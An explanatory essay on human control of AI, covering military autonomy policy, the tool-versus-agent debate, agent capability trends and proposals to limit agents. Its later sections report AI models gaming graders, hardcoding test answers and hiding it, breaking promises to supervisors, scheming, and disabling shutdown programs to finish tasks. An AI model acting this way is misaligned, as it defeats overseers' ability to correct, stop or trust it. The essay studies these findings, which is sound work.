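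American military planners now expect humans to have a smaller role. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It gives the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries as reasons American forces might need completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both the guidance and the reply may be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the guidance also covers the future.

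In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules the same month. Its draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require the Pentagon to ensure that operators can supervise a weapon, take manual control of it and shut it down. The Pentagon would also have to record how each weapon selected its targets and keep a register of failures and near misses.

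The draft would preserve the power to intervene but would not require approval of each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that is supposed to test them. The rules are part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

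### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies the software can also try to keep a person in the loop. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

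Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation. The judge found that the statute behind it concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

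A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product under the broader statute by training it to refuse certain tasks, even with good motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

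Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has overturned similar rulings before. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

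Each side can say it was defending human control. Anthropic wanted a person to make the final decision to use force, while the Pentagon wanted its commanders, not a supplier, to decide what its software would do. A tool is something its users can direct, so the Pentagon has a reasonable objection to software that may refuse an order. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why the government should also stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

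The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little when its customer has other suppliers. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to adopt AI models from several companies. It also ordered them to end contracts with firms that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A lasting restriction would have to bind every supplier, so it would have to come from a law or a treaty.

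### Killer robots and landmines

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 convention that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Any member of the convention can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November gave experts two more years to write an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the talks and that the United States had not supported binding rules.

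The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement because a binding treaty is still possible. Campaigners fear that armies will depend on the weapons before a treaty is agreed. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before the systems become "entrenched in military practice". Her concern is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

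Supporters of a ban could negotiate without the countries that object, as supporters of a landmine ban did. An anti-personnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because it explodes when anyone steps on it. In 1996, talks under the same 1980 convention produced only partial restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans mines that a person's presence or touch sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by command, so it effectively requires a human in the loop. More than 160 states eventually joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines.

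The mine ban has weakened where the military threat is greatest. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and their governments said they needed every means of defence. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, but the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal. Allan Dafoe's theory of military competition predicts such departures. It does less to explain why many other members, most of which have no such neighbour, gave up a cheap and useful weapon for a quarter of a century and have stayed in the treaty.

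A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to keep than a ban on one kind of mine, which soldiers can identify when they dig it up. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's approval, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update.

### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

Human approval has survived best in systems where a mistake would do the most harm. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a report of an American attack. His computers showed one missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov dismissed the report as false, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

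Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had a second source of evidence and an idea of what a real attack would look like, though another officer in his place might still have trusted the computer.

Soviet planners worried that an American strike might kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. They built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that entered service in 1985. According to *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, the system worked only if the leadership activated it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, it gave launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The planners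 had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed.

Perimeter shows that a person in the loop may still have little control. The officers in the bunker would have had no leaders to consult and perhaps little information beyond what the system gave them, though they could have refused to launch. Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure to act on a warning like Petrov's, because Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether the missiles were real.

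On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their brief statement was not binding and provided for no inspections, and Russia was not a party to it. The Senate's draft rules would go further by forbidding the American military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. They leave out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore still base the final decision on warnings and options produced by software.

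Amdahl's law matters less here because a country gains little by launching a few seconds sooner. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack. The pressure to hurry is greater for missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could destroy before they launch. A government can therefore help protect human judgment by choosing weapons that do not have to be launched quickly.

### Which kinds of control last

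The requirement that a human approve each act has lasted for nuclear launch, where decisions are extremely rare and delay can be more useful than speed. It is unlikely to last in trading or close defence, where human approval may take longer than all the other steps combined. Even where the requirement survives, it protects little if the person lacks the time to judge or the independent evidence to justify refusing.

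The ability to shut a system down is more durable in theory, since it has no drawback while the system works, but using it depends on having something to fall back on. On the day of its loss, Knight told clients to send their orders to other brokers, and the market carried on without it. A warship under missile attack has no such option, so its crew may have to leave a faulty gun switched on rather than be defenceless. An army that had lost its trained drone pilots after years of relying on software would be in a similar position, as a case of takeover by dependence.

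Limits set in advance seem most likely to last under competitive pressure because they barely slow the system down. They fail when nobody foresaw the danger or, as at Knight, when nobody connected them to the machine. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed such limits for autonomous weapons, including restrictions on what types of target a weapon may attack and where and for how long it may operate. A drone can follow these limits even after jamming has cut its link to the pilot. A stock exchange can enforce its limits on every trader, but an army that programs its drones to stop at a line on the map has no easy way to check that its enemy has done the same.

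## The idea of tool AI and the rise of AI agents

Software that only gives advice takes no action that a person would need to approve or block, so restricting AI to advice might spare people the problem that armies and stockbrokers face. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the institute, a small research group that expected AI to become far more intelligent than people and wanted to work out in advance how to give such an AI goals that people could live with. Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute to donors, partly because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

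### Google Maps and the two steps

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such software, because nothing in it works to make the driver follow the route.

He described tools and agents as programs that share a first step:

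1. Both calculate which action would do best by some chosen measure, given the data they have.
2. A tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries it out.

Tool AI, as people now use the term, informs or assists people but does not pursue goals of its own in the world. The term is narrower than "tool" in the general sense, which can include an agent such as a driverless taxi.

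The proposal depends on whether programmers can separate calculating from acting. If so, they can turn an agent into tool AI by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to display the result. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could give an answer aloud or just list its best candidates with a score for each. But the separation fails if software has to act to calculate well, as a scientist has to run experiments. It also fails if the display is itself a way of influencing the reader. And it achieves little if people carry out whatever the software displays.

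Karnofsky wanted tool AI because people could test it before relying on it. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched on an immensely powerful agent, even one whose designers had a careful proof that its goals were good. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Karnofsky had already discussed the main objections with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a phone call they published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Some people expected powerful AI to come from software that rewrites itself, which they thought would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky answered that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next. The hardest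 objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky granted that they might, but doubted that anyone so reckless would use the institute's safety theories either.

### Displaying a plan can be a way of acting

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied within weeks. He pointed out that most software acts without a person approving each step. A computer reallocates its memory, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture, without suggesting the change to anyone first, because getting approval would be more trouble than it was worth.

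Yudkowsky's main objection was that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but very hard to program. Google Maps has a known set of roads and a simple measure of a good route. A tool that could advise on anything would have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions nobody has tried, search an enormous number of plans and explain the one it picked. Yudkowsky thought people might not be able to understand the explanation. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions. If a future tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, scientists might have no way to check that the protein would work.

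Designers might then score the tool on how well people understood its reports, or how much they liked the results. The report would become an action the software chooses for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky suggested that if the score depended on the user's happiness, the software might try to persuade the user to take drugs.

Chatbots have since provided some support for this worry, because their developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thought the model behaved this way partly because the company had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A system can flatter users even if all it can do is display text. Karnofsky could correctly reply that his tool contained no instruction to please anybody. But his proposal then becomes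 a rule about how companies train their models, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether a program can send email.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only makes plans might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that this was obvious enough to make the institute negligent for not discussing it.

### A tool that recommends its own promotion

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even an honest tool might give dangerous advice:

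1. A user asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the user controls.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be quicker and cleverer than anything else the user has.
3. For almost any goal, a plan in which the AI acts will beat a plan in which it only advises.
4. So the best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

The plan could have much the same effect without making this explicit, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

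Armstrong's argument requires only that the software's search be broad enough to include plans about the software itself. Despite the title, the software doesn't have to want anything. One reader objected that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu. But Google Maps searches only roads, so it will never recommend turning itself into an agent. Designers can therefore avoid Armstrong's problem by keeping a tool narrow, though this also makes it less useful. Even if a broader tool did recommend becoming an agent, somebody would still have to accept the plan.

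Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This fits later events better than Armstrong's argument does, because people turned advisory systems into agents without any of those systems recommending it.

### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen had expected people to turn tool AIs into agents. The economic half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relies partly on Amdahl's law, which implies that waiting for human approval limits how fast a process can become. Gwern adds that people usually want a result, not advice about how to get it. For example, drivers use Google Maps to reach a destination, and would be happier to get there without driving.

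Human approval may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, a person and a computer play as a team. Gwern says the human contributed a great deal in the 1990s, but from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Human partners may remain useful for longer in work such as law or nursing, where the rules and the measure of success are less clear than in chess. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but thinks the pressure for it will always be there.

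The other half of his case is that agents will think better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a metal part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If an engineer gives it results from tests at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it can choose each test, it can try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range every time. Ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

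Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. It first learned to predict human players' moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. A robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements might never encounter a successful grip.

These examples show that a program learns better when it can try things out, but they are weaker evidence that the finished product has to act by itself. AlphaGo played its practice games inside DeepMind's computers, and professional players now use similar programs to suggest good moves. Gwern also uses the word "action" so broadly that it includes a program's choice to spend more computing on one part of a picture. By that definition, nearly all modern software has some agency, but choosing how to process a picture poses little risk to anyone.

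### The "superset" proof

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves exactly as a tool would. Where further actions are useless, it does as well as the tool. Where they help, it does better. In symbols, let T be the set of all the ways a tool can behave, A the set of all the ways an agent can behave, and V(x) the value of behaving in way x. Everything in T is also in A, so:

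max V(x) for x in A ≥ max V(x) for x in T

In other words, adding dishes to a menu cannot make its best dish worse.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that agents are at least as good as tools, and Gwern concedes that somebody could accept it and still think the two are equally intelligent. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a company has to use whatever agent its training produces, and that agent may choose badly even though it has more options. Gwern says training would find a good agent if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

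Much also depends on what V includes. Suppose a tool earns a firm $100 per task. An agent earns $120, but in one task out of a thousand it does $50,000 of damage, perhaps by deleting a client's records. The damage averages $50 per task, which reduces the agent's value to $70. An ideal agent would recognise the dangerous task and only give advice, but recognising it is hard. If the firm's clients bear the damage, the firm will still count $120 and choose the agent.

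The proof also treats a system that can act but does not as equivalent to one that cannot act. A guard who never fires a loaded gun behaves just like a guard with an empty one, but the people nearby have good reason to prefer the empty gun, because the loaded one could still be fired.

### Services and predictors

Other forecasters agreed that agents would be useful but expected them to play a smaller part. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people had confused general ability with a single general agent. He thought AI could come to do almost every job as a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited time and resources, a model he called comprehensive AI services. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, might get drafts from one service, strength tests from another and prices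 from a third. Services would also develop new AI, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system pursuing long-term goals.

Drexler allowed for agents among the services, as long as their assignments were limited. But if the engineer automates the transfer of drafts between services, and later the ordering of steel, the connected services begin to behave like the kind of agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

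Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, argued in November 2022 that the world is too unpredictable for very long plans to pay off. If so, people assisted by AI with short-term goals could compete with an AI that has long-term ones. Barak later told Gwern that the issue was more about specialisation than competition. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computing behind a model such as GPT-3.5 went into teaching it to predict text, and that a little further training then made it a chatbot. On this view, most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict, and agents are a specialised use of that ability. Barak did not deny that companies would build agents, nor did he claim that a human must always be in the loop.

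### From predicting text to buying things

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was essentially a predictor of this kind. But much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal, so a model that predicts such text well can also imitate that pursuit. Gwern writes that he had considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate it.

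Developers then added reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a scoring process called a grader rates them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. The grader for the first version of ChatGPT, in 2022, was a second model that predicted human ratings. OpenAI used reinforcement learning much more heavily in 2024 for o1, its first "reasoning" model. The method works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right.

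Developers also connected models to other software. The model writes a command, such as a web search, and a separate program runs it and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes the next command. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that repeated this loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but it showed that a small amount of code could turn a chatbot into an agent.

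Karnofsky was therefore right that the two steps would be separable, although people joined them to get work done. The model still produces only text, and a programmer can remove the program that executes its commands or make it ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs risky commands. Users who tire of the questions can turn them off with a setting called "--dangerously-skip-permissions".

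Companies also wanted AI agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, sometimes without being prompted. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

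### How much agents can do alone

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, most of which involve software. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

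p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a person four hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The latest figure in the table comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

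| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

Sixteen hours is two days' work for a programmer. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

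The newest estimates are also the least certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

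A tenfold increase in AI time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is too low for most jobs and that the tasks cover only software. Both objections are fair, but neither changes the direction of the trend.

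Agents are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Gwern's forecast has been the most accurate so far. As he predicted, companies built agents, customers paid for them, and training by trial and error brought large gains. Barak's figure of 99.9 per cent is out of date, since xAI's July 2025 presentation of Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing as the prediction stage. But leading agents are still first trained as predictors, and their weak judgment is consistent with Barak and Edelman's doubts about planning where results are slow or unclear. Drexler underestimated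 how much of the work of narrow services one general model would take over. The same model may write code, answer medical questions and order groceries. He was closer to the truth in expecting most assignments to have an end.

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why experts were not worried about AI, but that he no longer held that view after getting to know the field.

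### Pleasing the grader

These events show that people want agents and that companies will build them, but not whether people can keep agents under control. Reinforcement learning could make control harder if it teaches a model to pursue high scores instead of what its users asked for.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it cannot show how common the tendency is. The grader usually rewards what users want, and in those cases a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as an obedient one.

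To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the grader and the developers disagree. Simply telling the models about a disagreement did not work well, because they often recognised the test and chose the answer they expected to make a good impression. The researchers therefore further trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and transcripts of company meetings. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's graders favoured a certain style of code and its leadership favoured the opposite style, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described an AI choosing either style.

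The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies. If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials without it, models inferred that a style one party liked would please others too, and so adopted it.

The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training rather than to the method.

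They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The versions differed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing program that it needed to finish its task. This time the documents described the grader as rewarding either finished tasks or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

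| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. The late version had broken its promise about as often before the researchers trained it on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when the documents described honesty as something the grader rewards.

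Developers decide what the grader rewards, so this could be seen as reassuring. But graders make mistakes, and a model that is honest only to earn a score may stop being honest when it infers that nobody is scoring it. It would also do well on safety tests, but only to earn a high score.

Tests on two models from outside the team support the result. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained them in a way that led them to cheat by rewriting the tests for their code. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 86 for Redwood's version of it, but only from 2 to 15 for the version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

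The main evidence still comes from one training run of one model family, using versions without the safety training OpenAI gives a model before release. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the two-day projects at the top of METR's range. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether to trust that result.

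### Can people correct an agent?

Released models have also departed from their instructions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, and that users caught it hiding this. It attributes this behavior to training that rewards any cheating the grader misses. The problem persists in better models. Højmark and colleagues report that in 2026 METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

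Agents can also be hard to stop. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, this happened up to 97 per cent of the time. The researchers could still have cut the power. The experiment shows that an off switch should be placed where the agent cannot disable it.

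Other results suggest that developers can correct much of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) addresses scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, and the share of tests in which it did something covert fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, Højmark and colleagues note that such training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

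The evidence so far shows that control over agents is unreliable, but not that it is impossible. How much this unreliability matters depends on what an agent is allowed to do, since some actions cannot be undone. A Dots user can disconnect an account or return a pair of shoes, but cannot recall an email once someone has read it.

Restricting AI to advice would stop it from sending the wrong email, but people could still come to depend on it. Gwern observes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Drivers are free to ignore a navigation program, but he points out that so many follow the directions that these programs change traffic, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have blamed Google Maps and Waze for making it worse.

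## Proposals since 2025 to keep AI a tool

Companies now sell AI agents, so anyone who wants AI to remain a tool has to say what should be done about agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants governments to forbid the most powerful agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to build a highly intelligent system with no goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary regulation and supervision to be enough.

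### Aguirre's limits on computing

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these can be a tool, though perhaps a dangerous one. The chapter "Engineering the future" compares such a system to a chainsaw and one with all three to a pet tiger.

Aguirre proposes that governments limit the computing behind any AI output to 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, including training, and to 10^20 operations a second. The total limits how capable a model can become, and the rate limits how fast it can work. He calculates that the rate is roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A system running at the maximum rate would reach the total limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

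Such limits might be enforceable because few companies make the hardware. ASML is the only company that builds the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. A regulator could check a chip's location if the chip held a secret key for signing messages. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km from the sender. A chip could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, and renewal could require signatures from several governments.

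Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system lacks one of the properties or is reliably controllable.

| Example | What it lacks | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable general system that only answers questions | Autonomy | Ordinary, based on fault |
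| A self-driving car | Generality | Ordinary, plus existing rules for cars |
| A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | High intelligence | Ordinary, based on fault |
| An expert-level agent that can do most intellectual work | Nothing | Strict, and in some cases criminal |

When Aguirre published this proposal in March 2025, the last row described a future product. Agents that can finish two days' programming on their own now come close to it, so the rules would probably force companies to withdraw or limit products that customers already use.

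The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI became more efficient at the same rate, a government would have to lower the cap by a factor of about 98 (2.5^5) over five years to keep the same limit on ability. The cap would then be about 10^25 operations, the level at which Aguirre would only require companies to report what they are doing. As chips became cheaper, many more organisations could also afford that much computing.

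Aguirre concedes all this but replies that the caps would allow time to write rules based on what a system can do, and that the United States and China could reach an agreement while few companies are involved. He also admits that great powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they badly wanted. Both countries would therefore have to decide for themselves that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is not worth having.

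### Why Aguirre thinks a race has no winner

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that the first country to build superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. The essay defines control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive works for one day, the staff work for ten weeks. Even loyal staff would have to settle most questions without asking the executive, who would learn about them only from the staff's summaries. Disloyal staff would have ten weeks to prepare for each of the executive's decisions. Aguirre adds that companies in a race have little reason to slow down for the sake of control.

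The comparison is a strong argument against supervision that requires people to approve each decision, but a weaker one against limits set in advance, such as a broker's trading limit. An off switch with only two positions can stop a machine with billions of parts, though a system much cleverer than its designers might find a way to disable the switch that they had overlooked. Aguirre accepts that people might eventually control superintelligence through software with mathematically proven properties, if developers reversed most of their current priorities.

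The evidence so far comes from models that are not superintelligent, so it cannot establish that control is impossible. But a government may find winning the race unattractive without being certain of this, if it thinks the chance of losing control is high enough.

### An AI that predicts but wants nothing

Bengio accepts much of this diagnosis but blames how developers train AI, first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to score well with a grader. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to change them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded in Montreal, describe agency as a matter of degree in three respects: intelligence, the means to act, and the pursuit of goals. They want to increase intelligence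 while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how the system should work:

1. A program converts the training text into statements that separate what people said from what is true. "This diet cures cancer" becomes a record that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs count as facts.
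2. A predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It treats "the diet works" as one possible explanation of what the author wrote, alongside others, such as that the author was mistaken or was selling something.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, passes questions to the predictor and decides whether to release the answers.

Developers would never reward the Scientist AI's predictor for what happens after it answers. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true might learn to publish alarming forecasts, because a panic can ruin a healthy bank. The Scientist AI would train only on a fixed collection of data, so causing a panic could not improve its score.

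The predictor would also act as a guardrail, which blocks risky answers from the system itself or risky actions by other AI agents. It compares the chance of harm with and without the answer, using log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

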